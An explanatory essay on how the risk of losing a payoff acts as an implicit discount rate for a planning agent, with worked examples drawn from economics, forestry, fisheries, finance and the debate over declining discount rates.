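# Uncertainty as an implicit discount rate: how the risk of failure lowers the value of distant resources to a planning agent

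## What does it mean to say that risk discounts the future?

Discounting means giving a payoff less weight the later it comes. Economists, ecologists and designers of artificial agents all use it, though not always for the same reason. An agent may care less about next year than about today. Or it may care about both equally but think that next year's payoff might never arrive. The second agent also discounts, in the sense that it will sometimes choose a smaller near payoff over a larger distant one, even though its goals don't favour the near one. How much it discounts depends on how dangerous its situation is, and it stops discounting if the danger goes away.

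In the economics paper *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty. They reserve "time preference" for wanting the same satisfaction sooner rather than later.

### The basic terms

The present value of a later payoff is the amount that the agent would accept today in its place. If an agent would swap 100 units of some resource in a year's time for 95 units now, the 100 units have a present value of 95. The discount factor, γ, is the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff's value for each step of delay. Here it is 0.95 a year, so 100 units two years away are worth 100 × 0.95², or 90.25. The discount rate describes the same shrinkage as a proportional fall per unit of time, in this case about 5% a year. (A rate r that compounds yearly gives γ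 = 1/(1+r), and one that compounds continuously gives γ = exp(−r), where exp is the exponential function. At 5% these come to 0.952 and 0.951, and the continuous version makes the algebra shorter.)

Pure time preference, ρ, is the part of the discount rate that reflects caring less about payoffs just because they come later. Someone who prefers a holiday this summer to an equally good one next summer, when both are certain, has a positive ρ. In the discounted-utility model that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, well-being k periods ahead gets the weight (1/(1+ρ))^k. According to Frederick and colleagues, the model condensed a century of writing about people's motives for waiting or not waiting into a single number, ρ. Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, but economists adopted the model almost at once.

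We need two more terms to describe risk, and one example illustrates both. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin describe a blackbird that waits by a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows, which eat unripe berries, may strip the bush first. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that the crows arrive, given that they have not arrived yet. Because of that condition, a constant hazard of 10% a year removes roughly a tenth of the remaining chance that the crows have stayed away, so that chance never quite reaches zero.

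The survival function, S(t), is the probability that nothing has destroyed the payoff by time t. It starts at 1 and falls. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses the fact that a payoff which has lasted until one date will last until a later one with a probability equal to S at the later date divided by S at the earlier date. If S is 0.37 at ten years and 0.14 at twenty, a payoff that is still there after ten years has a chance of 0.14/0.37, or about 0.38, of lasting ten more.

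### From a hazard to a discount

Suppose a payoff R is due at time t and the hazard λ is constant. We can divide the wait into n short slices, each of length t/n. If the payoff has survived to the start of a slice, it is lost during that slice with a probability of about λt/n. It therefore survives all n slices with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λt), the survival function for a constant hazard, as n grows.

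The agent gets R with probability exp(−λt) and nothing otherwise. The average of the two outcomes is

R·exp(−λt) + 0·(1 − exp(−λt)) = R·exp(−λt).

This is also exactly the value that an agent facing no risk at all would put on R if it discounted at the rate λ. Schultheis and colleagues accordingly read the discount function as a survival function. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, gives the conditions. The hazard has to be known and constant, and the recipient has to be risk-neutral, which means that a gamble and its average are worth the same to it. (Sozou's own interest was in hazards that the recipient does not know.)

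Now let the agent have some pure time preference as well. Even if R does arrive, it is worth only R·exp(−ρt) to the agent today. Multiplying by the chance of arrival gives

R·exp(−ρt)·exp(−λt) = R·exp(−(ρ+λ)t).

The exponents add, so an agent with a ρ of 3% and a hazard rate of 7% values every later payoff as if discounting at a single rate of 10%.

When time is divided into steps and the payoff has a chance p of being lost at each step, it survives t steps with probability (1−p)^t, so 1−p acts as the discount factor. With pure time preference at rate ρ, the weight becomes ((1−p)/(1+ρ))^t. Planning algorithms mostly use this stepwise version, which has a forerunner in Lloyd Shapley's games that stop with some probability after each move. The stepwise and continuous versions are equivalent when p = 1 − exp(−λ), so a hazard rate of 10% a year means a 9.5% chance of loss within the first year.

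The idea is much older than the formula. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae argued that dangerous trades and unhealthy climates make people save less. Frederick and colleagues quote him as writing that "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals." According to *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011), Irving Fisher, whose work on interest shaped the economics of saving, gave the chance of dying in the meantime as a reason to discount the future.

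The economic statement that later writers build on came from Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Earlier models of how a person spreads spending over a lifetime had mostly fixed the date of death in advance. Yaari made it random. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, writes the resulting expected lifetime utility as

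∫ S(t)·α(t)·u(c(t)) dt,

where c(t) is spending at age t, u is the satisfaction that it brings, and α(t) is the discount for pure time preference. Put in exp(−λt) for S(t) and exp(−ρt) for α(t), and the weight on each moment's satisfaction is exp(−(ρ+λ)t), as before. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2012), in *Optimal Retirement Consumption with a Stochastic Force of Mortality*, credit Yaari with putting Fisher's claim on a rigorous footing. The mortality rate simply joins the subjective discount rate.

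In the model in Barro and Friedman's *On Uncertain Lifetimes* (1977), the risk of death gives a person no reason to spend early if they can buy life insurance and annuities (contracts that pay out only while the buyer is alive) at actuarially fair prices. An insurer that owes nothing to the dead can pay the living more. At a 10% hazard and a market interest rate of zero, one unit set aside for twenty years and payable only on survival should fairly grow to exp(2), or about 7.4 units, which offsets the buyer's survival discount of exp(−2). The survival probabilities cancel because they appear in both the person's budget and their objective, though the discount on future satisfaction remains. Barro and Friedman point out that one of the cases in Yaari's own paper already has this property. The plain formula therefore describes an agent that cannot buy such cover at a fair price.

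### Three ways to lose a payoff

So far λ has lumped together everything that can go wrong. It helps to separate three sources of loss.

First, the plan may fail because a tool breaks, the agent has misjudged what the site contains, or a partner does not deliver. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) treat a promise that lacks credibility in this way. Its value falls as the wait gets longer, in addition to any discounting from pure time preference. Second, the environment may change. Crows or a competitor may take the resource, or a new law may void the agent's claim. Finally, the agent may not survive to use the payoff, even if it arrives on time.

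If the three strike independently, the payoff's chance of escaping all of them is the product exp(−λ₁t)·exp(−λ₂t)·exp(−λ₃t), so the combined hazard is the sum λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses a stepwise version of this sum. Each person faces an individual death risk m per period and humanity faces an extinction risk M, so a person's chance of dying in a given period is M + m − Mm. Subtracting Mm avoids double-counting the overlap between the two risks, which hardly matters when both are small (with both at 1%, the total is 1.99% rather than 2%). A purely selfish person in this model discounts at the combined risk and has no reason to distinguish between its two sources.

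An agent with wider goals does have a reason to value payoffs that arrive after its own destruction, because it loses only those that depend on it. The version of Yaari's model that Huang and colleagues review leaves out any wish to provide for others after death, which Rae had counted among the main reasons people save. Someone who has planted a forest and wants it to be standing in a hundred years can still achieve that after dying, although they will not be there to tend it. For such an agent, the risk of its own destruction discounts the future only to the extent that the goal depends on its continued work.

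### Two deposits

Suppose an agent can exploit only one of two resource deposits. The near one yields 100 units in one year, and the far one yields 1,000 units in twenty years. The agent has no pure time preference, so a unit in year twenty is worth as much to it as a unit in year one, and it judges gambles by their average payoff. Whichever deposit it chooses, it faces the same constant risk per year of losing the payoff while it waits.

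| Hazard per year | Near deposit (100 units, 1 year) | Far deposit (1,000 units, 20 years) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | far |
| 5% | 95.1 | 367.9 | far |
| 10% | 90.5 | 135.3 | far |
| 15% | 86.1 | 49.8 | near |
| 20% | 81.9 | 18.3 | near |

Going from 10% to 15% takes less than five units off the near deposit and more than eighty-five off the far one, because the extra risk acts once on the first and twenty times over on the second. The choice flips where the two values are equal:

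100·exp(−λ) = 1,000·exp(−20λ), so exp(19λ) = 10, and λ = ln(10)/19.

That is about 12.1% a year, and at this hazard both deposits are worth 88.6 units. The 19 in the formula is the gap between the two dates, and the 10 is the ratio of the two amounts. Making the far deposit ten times larger, at 10,000 units, would only double the threshold, to about 24.2%, because ln(100) is twice ln(10).

### Telling risk from impatience

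An observer who doesn't know that this agent faces a 15% hazard would see it take 100 units next year and leave 1,000 units in the ground. The observer would naturally conclude that the agent is impatient, with a discount rate somewhere above 12.1%. This is the agent's implicit discount rate, which the observer infers from choices that are in fact responses to risk. It may predict the agent's next choices perfectly well, but it is wrong as a description of what the agent wants, because the agent's ρ is zero.

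Observing more of an agent's choices does not help separate impatience from perceived risk as long as the risk stays constant. An agent with no pure time preference (ρ) that expects a hazard (λ) of 15% will rank any two deposits, whatever their sizes and dates, the same way as an agent with a ρ of 5% that expects a hazard of 10%, or one with a ρ of 15% that expects no risk, because ρ + λ is 15% in each case. Huang and colleagues make a similar complaint about the economics of retirement, where it is hard to tell from people's spending whether they are impatient or responding to a mortality rate whose course is known in advance.

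An observer can tell the three agents apart by changing the risk. If each agent receives a full and believable guarantee that either payoff will arrive and that the agent will be there to use it, the first compares 100 with 1,000 and switches to the far deposit. The second compares 95.1 with 367.9 and also switches. The third still compares 86.1 with 49.8 and stays with the near one. To tell the first two apart, the observer can lower the hazard gradually and note when each switches. An agent switches when the hazard falls to 12.1% minus ρ, which is 12.1% for the first agent and 7.1% for the second.

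Removing only part of an agent's risk can mislead an observer. Suppose the first agent's 15% hazard consists of 8% for failure of the plan, 5% for changes in the environment and 2% for its own destruction. Protecting only the agent lowers the total to 13%, at which the near deposit is worth 87.8 and the far one 74.3. The agent still chooses the near deposit, and a hasty observer would conclude that it is impatient. Securing the plan instead lowers the hazard to 7%, and the agent chooses the far deposit, which is then worth 246.6 to the near one's 93.2. An observer can conclude little from one unchanged choice without knowing how much risk was removed and how much remains.

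Economic models of retirement make the same comparison by varying the expected age of death. In *Habit Formation, Labor Supply, and the Dynamics of Retirement and Annuitization* (2026), the effective discount rate is pure time preference plus the current mortality rate. A person whose most likely age of death is 60 works less and consumes more today than one whose most likely age of death is 80. The first person behaves less patiently because their chances of survival are lower. These results come from a model, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence that real retirees follow it.

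Bommier compares Yaari's model with a rival in which people have no pure time preference but consume early because they dislike the prospect of a life that is both short and poor. Under any one fixed pattern of mortality, the rival can match Yaari's model as closely as one likes, so only a change in mortality can distinguish the two. In Yaari's model, lowering the death rate by one percentage point lowers the discount rate by one point. In the rival, all impatience comes from mortality, and the same change can lower the discount rate by considerably more. If a choice flips when the risk falls, risk was part of the cause, but an observer must measure how much the discount rate changed to tell whether risk simply adds to it, as exp(−(ρ+λ)t) requires. Bommier wrote in 2007 that no empirical study had yet tested Yaari's model by comparing people with different mortality.

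## When does a risk act like a constant discount rate, and when does it not?

A constant hazard adds to the discount rate one for one, which means that an agent could leave the risk out of its plans and simply discount more steeply. The shortcut is exact under four conditions:

- The hazard rate is the same at every moment of the wait.
- The risk accrues with waiting, so a payoff twice as far away faces it for twice as long.
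- Nothing that the agent does changes the hazard.
- Failure leaves nothing to collect.

The agent must also know the hazard and judge gambles by their average value, as Sozou required. Both conditions hold in all the examples below, and pure time preference is zero unless an example gives a rate.

Forestry illustrates these conditions because trees are exposed to wind, fire and theft for decades before they are sold. According to Price (2011), in *When and to what extent do risk premia work?*, adding the rate of such a threat to the discount rate gives the right age for felling and replanting only if the threat is constant over the crop's whole life and destroys the crop completely when it strikes. The result still holds if the forester earns income from selling thinned trees before the final felling. Reed and Apaloo, in *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing*,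 consider how the agent's own actions affect the risk. If thinning does not affect the fire hazard, the manager can plan as though there were no fires, using a discount rate raised by the hazard. But foresters believe that thinning temporarily raises the hazard. If so, the right addition to the discount rate would depend on the thinning decision it was supposed to guide.

A constant discount rate can also arise without risk. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) explains that it applies to guaranteed money payments because someone who is paid earlier can invest the money at a riskless interest rate.

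To test whether a given risk fits the constant-rate form, write F(t) for the fraction of the payoff that the agent expects to receive, on average, after a delay t. The implicit discount rate for that delay is

−ln F(t) / t.

With a constant hazard λ, F(t) is exp(−λt) and the formula gives λ at every delay. If the formula gives different rates at different delays, no constant discount rate has the same effect as the risk.

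### A single risk at the start

Suppose an agent begins a 20-year project with machinery that has a 50% chance of not working. The agent learns on the first day whether the machinery works, and nothing can go wrong afterwards. F(t) is then 0.5 for every delay t, so the implicit discount rate is ln(2)/t.

At 20 years that comes to 3.5% a year. An analyst who used 3.5% as the project's discount rate for a payoff at year 40 would keep only 25% of its value, when the correct figure is still 50%. At year 5 the same rate would keep 84%, which is too high. The correct rate is 13.9% at five years and 1.7% at forty.

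A one-off risk also affects choices differently from a constant discount rate. If a 50% chance of failure applies equally to the near deposit of 100 units and the far one of 1,000, their expected values fall to 50 and 500, and the agent still prefers the far one. A higher chance of failure doesn't change the ranking. If only the far deposit needs the untested machinery, the agent switches to the near one once the chance of failure exceeds 90%, however long the wait.

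Many projects combine an initial risk with a continuing one. If the machinery has a 50% chance of working and a 3% annual hazard follows, F(t) is 0.5·exp(−0.03t). The implicit rate is 6.5% at twenty years and 4.7% at forty, and it keeps falling towards 3% as the initial risk is averaged over more years.

Finance researchers have argued about this problem since the 1960s. Companies commonly value a risky project by discounting its expected income at a rate that includes a premium for risk. In *Conceptual Problems in the Use of Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates* (1966), Robichek and Myers objected that this implicitly assumes investors expect the uncertainty to resolve at a constant rate over time. Their central passage, quoted in Halliwell's *The Conditional Validity of Risk-Adjusted Discounting*, calls time and risk "logically separate variables". A single rate can account for both only if that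 assumption holds.

The alternative is to adjust for risk and for time in two steps. The investor first replaces each year's uncertain income with its certainty equivalent, the sure amount that they value exactly as much as the gamble, and then discounts the sure amounts at a riskless rate. Let X be the average income expected in year t, a(t) the fraction of it that the investor would accept for certain, i the riskless rate and r the risk-adjusted rate. The two methods agree if

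a(t)·X/(1+i)^t = X/(1+r)^t, which requires a(t) = ((1+i)/(1+r))^t.

The fraction a(t) therefore has to shrink by the same proportion every year. With a riskless rate of 3% and a risk-adjusted rate of 10%, it would have to be 0.94 in year 1, 0.52 in year 10 and 0.27 in year 20. In the machinery project, a risk-neutral investor would accept half of the promised income in every one of those years. (In finance, X has usually been averaged over success and failure already, and the premium pays for risk aversion. The problem of timing is the same.)

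Chen (1967), in *Valuation Under Uncertainty*, called the criticism unfounded, and Robichek and Myers (1968) rejected his charge as unfounded in a comment with the same title. The two sides may have disagreed less than this exchange suggests. According to Wilson and Shailer (2004), in *The Term Structure of Discount Rates and Capital Budgeting Practice*, Chen found that a constant premium matches certainty equivalents only if riskiness grows at a constant rate, which is hard to distinguish from the condition Robichek and Myers had set.

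Halliwell, an actuary, describes a share for which a single discount rate is correct. Its average dividend and the size of the swings around that average grow together, exponentially and without end. He leaves readers to judge how often real decisions resemble this case. He also argues that while an asset's uncertainty is not changing, its price should grow at the riskless rate. For example, if a biotech company expects a regulator's verdict in year five, the verdict threatens income due in year six and year thirty equally, but not income due in year three. A single risk-adjusted rate would discount the year-thirty income for twenty-four more years of risk than the year-six income, even though the risk from the verdict ended in year five.

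Damodaran (2016), in *The D(discount) rate is a receptacle for your hopes and fears*, recommends keeping this kind of risk out of the discount rate. He calls it truncation risk, meaning anything that can end a company's life, and would give it an explicit probability in a decision tree. He complains that venture capitalists raise the rate instead. His approach isn't always necessary, because a constant hazard of total loss gives the same value whether the analyst uses a tree or a higher rate. But for a drug approval or a start-up's first product, only the tree values both near and distant payoffs correctly.

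Most practitioners have kept using a single rate. Wilson and Shailer cite surveys in which most companies used one and few used certainty equivalents, perhaps because certainty equivalents are hard to estimate and managers are more familiar with interest rates. Business Law Today's *Discounting in Valuation Litigation* still describes one rate for all future cash flows as the traditional approach in commercial disputes, with several rates used in certain cases. Wilson and Shailer point out that there is always a single rate that gives the correct value of a particular project. That rate has to be recalculated whenever the size or timing of the payoffs changes, as the 3.5% in the machinery example would.

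### Hazards that fall or rise with time

A new venture may be most fragile in its first years, while a machine grows more likely to break as it wears out. The survival function for a changing hazard is exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up over the whole wait. Engineers and statisticians often use the Weibull curve for this:

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^k).

The scale τ is the time at which the chance of survival has dropped to 37%, and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant at 1/τ if k = 1, falls over time if k < 1, and rises if k > 1. The implicit discount rate is (1/τ)·(t/τ)^(k−1), so it depends on the delay unless k = 1. The table uses τ = 10 years and shows the chance of survival, with the implicit annual rate in brackets.

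| Delay | Falling hazard (k = 0.5) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.729 (31.6%) | 0.905 (10%) | 0.990 (1%) |
| 10 years | 0.368 (10%) | 0.368 (10%) | 0.368 (10%) |
| 20 years | 0.243 (7.1%) | 0.135 (10%) | 0.018 (20%) |
| 40 years | 0.135 (5%) | 0.018 (10%) | about 0.0000001 (40%) |

Anyone who measured survival only at ten years would report 10% a year for all three and be badly wrong about most other dates. The way the hazard changes over time can determine which of the two deposits is worth more. Under the falling hazard, the near one is worth 72.9 and the far one 243.1. Under the rising hazard, they are worth 99.0 and 18.3, so the agent takes the near one.

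The constant hazard is also the only memoryless one, as Schultheis and colleagues note, meaning that the agent's chance of surviving the next ten years is the same however long it has already survived. With any other hazard, an agent may respond differently to the same offer at different dates. For example, suppose an agent facing the falling hazard used earlier can choose between 100 units in one year and 250 units in twenty. At the start these are worth 72.9 and 60.8, so it prefers the 100. If nothing has gone wrong ten years later and it gets the same offer with the same delays, the options are worth 95.2 and 120.2, so it prefers the 250.

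The agent's preferences have not changed, although an observer might think it had grown more patient. At the start, it would have valued 100 units due in year 11 at 35.0 and 250 units due in year 30 at 44.2, so it would already have preferred the larger amount. Its plans are consistent, and only the danger has changed. Planning is less convenient, however. Under a constant hazard the best action depends only on the agent's situation, whereas in the general model of Schultheis and colleagues it also depends on the date.

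There is little evidence on whether the risks of business projects usually rise or fall over time. Wilson and Shailer think discount rates should normally rise with the horizon, but at a slowing pace. For example, once a company has built a plant that suits only one customer, that customer may go bankrupt or exploit the company's dependence to force down the price, and both dangers can grow as the horizon lengthens. They admit that few data exist on how such risks develop, and they can measure only the interest-rate part.

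### Losses that leave something behind

So far each failure has wiped out the payoff. Now suppose that shocks arrive at a constant rate λ and that each removes a fraction L of whatever is left. After n shocks, (1−L)^n of the payoff remains. The number of shocks in a time t follows the Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent events at a constant rate, so the expected fraction is the sum over all n of

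exp(−λt)·(λt)^n/n! · (1−L)^n = exp(−λLt).

This again gives a constant discount rate, but it is λL instead of λ. With a 20% annual rate of shocks that each destroy a quarter of the resources, the agent should discount at 5% a year and expect to keep 36.8% after twenty years. If it treated every shock as a total loss, it would discount at 20% and expect to keep 1.8%. Given the other conditions, total destruction is therefore sufficient for a risk to act like a constant discount rate, but not necessary.

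The result depends on each shock taking a share of what remains. Suppose instead that each shock takes a fixed quarter of the original amount, as when a storehouse loses one of its four rooms in each flood, so that four shocks leave nothing. The expected fraction remaining is then 75.1% after five years and 19.5% after twenty, and the implicit rate rises from 5.7% to 8.2%.

The equivalence also fails when some value can be salvaged after a loss. When a storm flattens a forest, the owner sells the damaged timber and replants sooner than planned. Price finds that in this case, adding the threat to the discount rate gives the wrong felling age and the wrong value. With partial salvage, the best felling age may be later or earlier than it would be with no threat.

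A change in the environment can likewise leave part of a plan intact. Suppose that an agent commits itself to a plan for a distant site, and that the conditions for which it designed the plan change at a constant rate c. After the change the plan still works, but yields only a fraction q of what it would have yielded. Further changes make it no worse. By time t the conditions are unchanged with probability exp(−ct), so the expected fraction is

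1·exp(−ct) + q·(1 − exp(−ct)) = q + (1−q)·exp(−ct).

With c at 0.1 a year and q at 0.4, the fraction is 0.48 after twenty years and 0.41 after forty. After a century it is barely above 0.40, because it levels off at q. The implicit rate starts near 6%, or c(1−q), and falls to 3.7% at twenty years and 0.9% at a hundred. Someone who extended the twenty-year rate to a century would expect to keep about 2.6%, less than a fifteenth of the correct 40%.

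Unlike the repeated shocks, later changes here do no further damage. If each one again cut the yield to 40% of its current level, the earlier formula would apply with L equal to 0.6, and the expected fraction would fall to exp(−1.2), or 0.30, at twenty years and continue toward zero. Which description fits depends on the case. A plan can lose its main customer only once, but successive tax rises can each take a further share.

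The levelling off can determine which deposit the agent chooses. If q is 0.4 for both deposits, the far one never falls below 400 units and the near one never rises above 100, so the agent prefers the far one at any rate of change. A hazard of complete loss would lead the agent to prefer the near one at 12.1% a year.

Weitzman (2012), in *Rare Disasters, Tail-Hedged Investments, and Risk-Adjusted Discount Rates*, arrives at a similar structure for long-term public investments, including those against climate change. He argues that an analyst combining a risky rate with a riskless one should average the two discount factors, not the two rates. The part discounted at the higher rate shrinks faster, so the effective rate declines over time to the lower, riskless rate. The surviving fraction q in the formula above corresponds to the riskless share.

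### Plans that the agent can revise

The agent in the last example kept to its original plan even after the change. If it can notice the change and choose again, q becomes the average yield of the best plan available afterwards. That is at least as high as the old plan's yield, provided that noticing and switching take no time or resources, and it may be greater than 1. With q at 1.5 and c at 0.1, the expected fraction after twenty years is 1.43. Delay then makes the option more valuable, whereas a constant positive discount rate would lower its value.

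A two-stage decision shows where the extra value comes from. An agent can spend 20 units now on a road to a remote ore deposit. In ten years, it must decide whether to spend another 100 to open a mine.

If the ore is certain to be worth 110, opening the mine earns 10. The road costs more than that, so the agent does not build it. If the ore will instead be worth either 200 or 20 by year ten, with equal probability, its average value is still 110. An agent committed to opening the mine gains 100 or loses 80, an average gain of 10, so it still should not build the road. But an agent that can learn the ore's value before deciding opens the mine only if the ore is worth 200. It gains 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 50, so the road is worth building.

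Adding a 5% annual hazard that destroys the whole opportunity during the ten years would cut the 50 to 30.3. This is still more than the road costs, and three times the 10 that the second stage was worth without any risk. An observer who compared 30.3 with 10 would infer a *negative* discount rate of about −11% a year.

Change can still lower the value of the distant option for a flexible agent. Suppose the ore will be worth 110 or 20, so conditions can only get worse. The committed agent now loses 35 on average. The flexible agent opens the mine half of the time and earns 10 when it does, for an average of 5, which is less than the 10 it would have earned in an unchanging world. Here, change raises the value of the distant option only if it can raise the ore's value as well as lower it, and only if the agent learns that value before it spends the 100.

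Finance calls such opportunities real options. Wilson and Shailer caution that a real-options analysis values each possible outcome with the same method as ordinary discounting and has the same limitations, so an analyst who maps the outcomes correctly can still discount them at the wrong rate.

The ability to adapt can also cancel a risk's effect on present behaviour without making anyone better off. In *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010) study a manager who harvests a renewable resource, such as a fishery, that may shift for the worse. They compare a collapse, in which the whole stock disappears, with a change in which the fish survive but reproduce more slowly. In both cases the shift arrives at a constant rate that the manager cannot influence.

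Without risk, the best policy is to hold the stock at the level where the extra growth from one more unit of fish equals the discount rate. The illustrative growth curve is s(1−s), where s is the stock as a share of the most the waters can support. One more unit adds growth of 1−2s, so at a discount rate of 5% the manager keeps s at 0.475. A 10% annual hazard of collapse has the same effect as raising the discount rate to 15%, so the manager fishes the stock down to 0.425.

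If the same 10% hazard would only slow growth, the manager keeps the stock at 0.475, as if there were no threat. In the paper's example, the shift cuts the waters' capacity by a quarter, and the best stock afterward is about 0.356. The manager can sell the surplus immediately at an unchanged price, so an extra fish left in the water today is worth as much after the shift as before it. The fishery as a whole does lose value, but fishing faster beforehand would not prevent any of that loss.

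That result depends on the model's assumptions that the price is constant and that there is no practical limit on how fast the manager can harvest. If the manager could sell the surplus only slowly, or only at a falling price, an extra fish would lose some value when the shift happened, and part of the hazard would again be a reason to fish sooner. The result also requires that fishing not affect the hazard. Polasky and colleagues find that the manager should fish less when a smaller stock makes slower growth more likely.

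## What if the agent does not know how large the risk is?

An agent that plans to mine an unfamiliar site may be fairly sure that the yearly risk there is constant, but have little idea whether it is 2% or 30%. If the agent discounts at the average of the possible risks, it will undervalue resources far in the future, sometimes by a large factor.

Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 5% or 25% a year. A payoff due in twenty years survives with a probability of 0.368 in the first case and 0.007 in the second, for an average of 0.187. If the hazard were known to be 15%, the probability would be only 0.050. This agent values the far deposit of 1,000 units at 187.3 and the near deposit of 100 units at 86.5, so it chooses the far one. It chose the near one when it knew the hazard was 15%.

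The two cases do not offset each other, because a probability can't fall below zero. A known hazard of 15% already removes 95% of the far deposit's value, so raising the hazard to 25% can remove at most the remaining 5%, while lowering it to 5% restores far more.

### The hyperbolic curve

Sozou worked out what happens when the agent considers every possible hazard. Its beliefs before it has any evidence are called its prior. In his main case the prior is an exponential distribution with mean k, which gives a hazard λ the weight (1/k)·exp(−λ/k), so that low hazards are the most likely and higher ones progressively less so. The chance of surviving to time t is the average of exp(−λt) under these weights:

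S(t) = ∫ (1/k)·exp(−λ/k)·exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt),

where the integral runs over all hazards from zero upward. This is the hyperbolic discount function, a curve that psychologists have often fitted to the choices of animals and people.

The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. After a delay of t years, it declines at a rate of k/(1+kt). With k at 15% a year, that rate is 15% at the start, 6% at ten years, 3.75% at twenty and under 1% at a hundred. The implicit discount rate for the whole wait falls more slowly, and is 6.9% at twenty years. On this curve, the near deposit is worth 100/1.15, or 87 units, and the far one 1,000/4, or 250.

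Each hazard the agent considers possible is constant over time. The rate falls because higher hazards contribute less to the average chance of survival as the period gets longer. In this example, hazards below 5% have a 28% prior probability but account for 74% of the far deposit's chance of surviving twenty years. Hazards above 15% have a 37% prior probability and account for less than 2% of that chance.

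A hyperbolic curve does not prove that an agent is unsure of its hazard. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* derives the same kind of curve for an agent that tries to maximize its reward per unit of time.

### How much uncertainty does it take?

The exponential prior is very spread out, since its standard deviation equals its mean. To see what a better-informed agent would do, we can use the gamma distribution, which has the exponential as a special case. It has two parameters, a and b, with a mean of a/b and a standard deviation of √a/b. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, and Schultheis and colleagues both use it, and it gives

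S(t) = (b/(b+t))^a.

Setting a to 1 and b to 1/k recovers 1/(1+kt). Raising a and b by the same factor narrows the spread without changing the mean, and in the limit the curve becomes exponential again. The table keeps the mean hazard at 15% a year.

| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Near deposit | Far deposit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points (known hazard) | 86.1 | 49.8 | near |
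| 5 points | 86.2 | 75.1 | near |
| 7.5 points | 86.3 | 106.6 | far |
| 15 points (exponential prior) | 87.0 | 250.0 | far |

The agent's choice changes at a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The value of the near deposit hardly changes, because over one year it depends almost entirely on the average hazard.

The discount also depends on the shape of the prior. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) includes a table that matches several priors to their discount functions. A prior that spreads belief evenly between zero and some maximum h gives (1 − exp(−ht))/(ht). If h is 30%, so that the mean is again 15%, the far deposit is worth 166.3. At long delays, the discount depends most on how much probability the agent gives to very low hazards. If the agent is certain that the hazard is at least 10%, its discount rate will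 never drop below 10%, however uncertain it is about the rest.

All of this assumes that the agent can assign probabilities to the hazards. An agent that cannot do so needs a different rule, such as planning for the worst case.

### Weitzman's argument about the far future

Economists encountered the same mathematics when they tried to value the benefits of limiting climate change, which arrive over centuries. Comparing those benefits with today's costs requires an interest rate for the whole period. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that nobody can know this rate because it depends on how productive capital will be in a world we can barely imagine, just as people a century earlier could barely have imagined computers and airplanes.

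An interest rate doesn't destroy a payoff. It measures what the same money could have earned elsewhere. But an interest rate r shrinks present value by exp(−rt), just as a hazard does. Weitzman therefore gave each possible rate r_j a probability p_j and averaged the discount factors, as in his later work on risky investments. The effective discount rate at time t is then a weighted average of the possible rates, in which r_j has a weight proportional to

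p_j·exp(−r_j·t).

As t grows, the lowest rate's share of the total weight approaches 100%. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. At ten years, the lower rate has 65% of the weight and the effective rate is 3.1%. At a hundred years, it has over 99% and the effective rate is barely above 1%. A benefit of 100 units due in a century is worth 18.4 units today, ten times as much as it would be at the average rate of 4%.

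The main objection came from the economist Christian Gollier, who averaged the future value of a unit invested today rather than the present value of a future unit. In the same example, the unit grows to about 2.7 units after a century at 1% and to about 1,097 at 7%, for an average of 550. By this standard, 100 units due in a century are worth only 0.18 units today, which is equivalent to discounting at 6.3% a year. Over longer periods, the rate approaches the *highest* possible one. Both averages look reasonable, but the present values they give here differ by a factor of a hundred.

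In *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, Gollier (2009) complained that Weitzman had simply assumed his rule of accepting any project whose present value is positive on average. In *Yes, We Should Discount the Far-Distant Future at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Freeman (2010) defended the rule by showing that a planner who instead looks at average future value can reject projects that would raise expected well-being. Uncertainty about interest rates raises the average future value of an investment, but it lowers the well-being of a planner who wants to spread consumption evenly over time.

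Gollier and Weitzman, the two main parties, then settled the matter together in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?* (2010). They conclude that the puzzle disappears when people choose their consumption optimally, and that the long-run rate does decline toward its lowest possible value. According to the working version, Gollier and Weitzman (2009), the probabilities also need adjusting for risk. The simple averages treat a unit as equally valuable in every scenario, although it matters more to people in scenarios where they have little. After the adjustment, the two calculations agree. The conclusion favours Weitzman, but it depends on facts about consumption that neither simple average includes.

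An agent facing an unknown hazard doesn't have this problem. The average of exp(−λt) over the possible hazard rates λ is the probability that a payoff due at time t arrives, and a risk-neutral agent with no pure time preference needs only this probability to discount the payoff.

Both arguments require the unknown rate to persist. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), which uses two centuries of data on American interest rates, derives lower discount rates for the distant future when the uncertain rate is highly correlated over time. The same is true of hazards. If the agent's hazard is drawn afresh each year from the exponential prior with a mean of 15%, a payoff survives each year with a probability of 1/1.15, whatever happened the year before, so the agent's discount factor is constant. The far deposit is then worth 61.1 and the near one 87.0, so the agent goes back to the near one.

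Governments have taken up Weitzman's idea. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman, Groom and Pizer, 2014) reports that the United Kingdom and France had replaced a constant discount rate with a declining one, and considers whether the United States should do the same.

### Does the agent change its mind?

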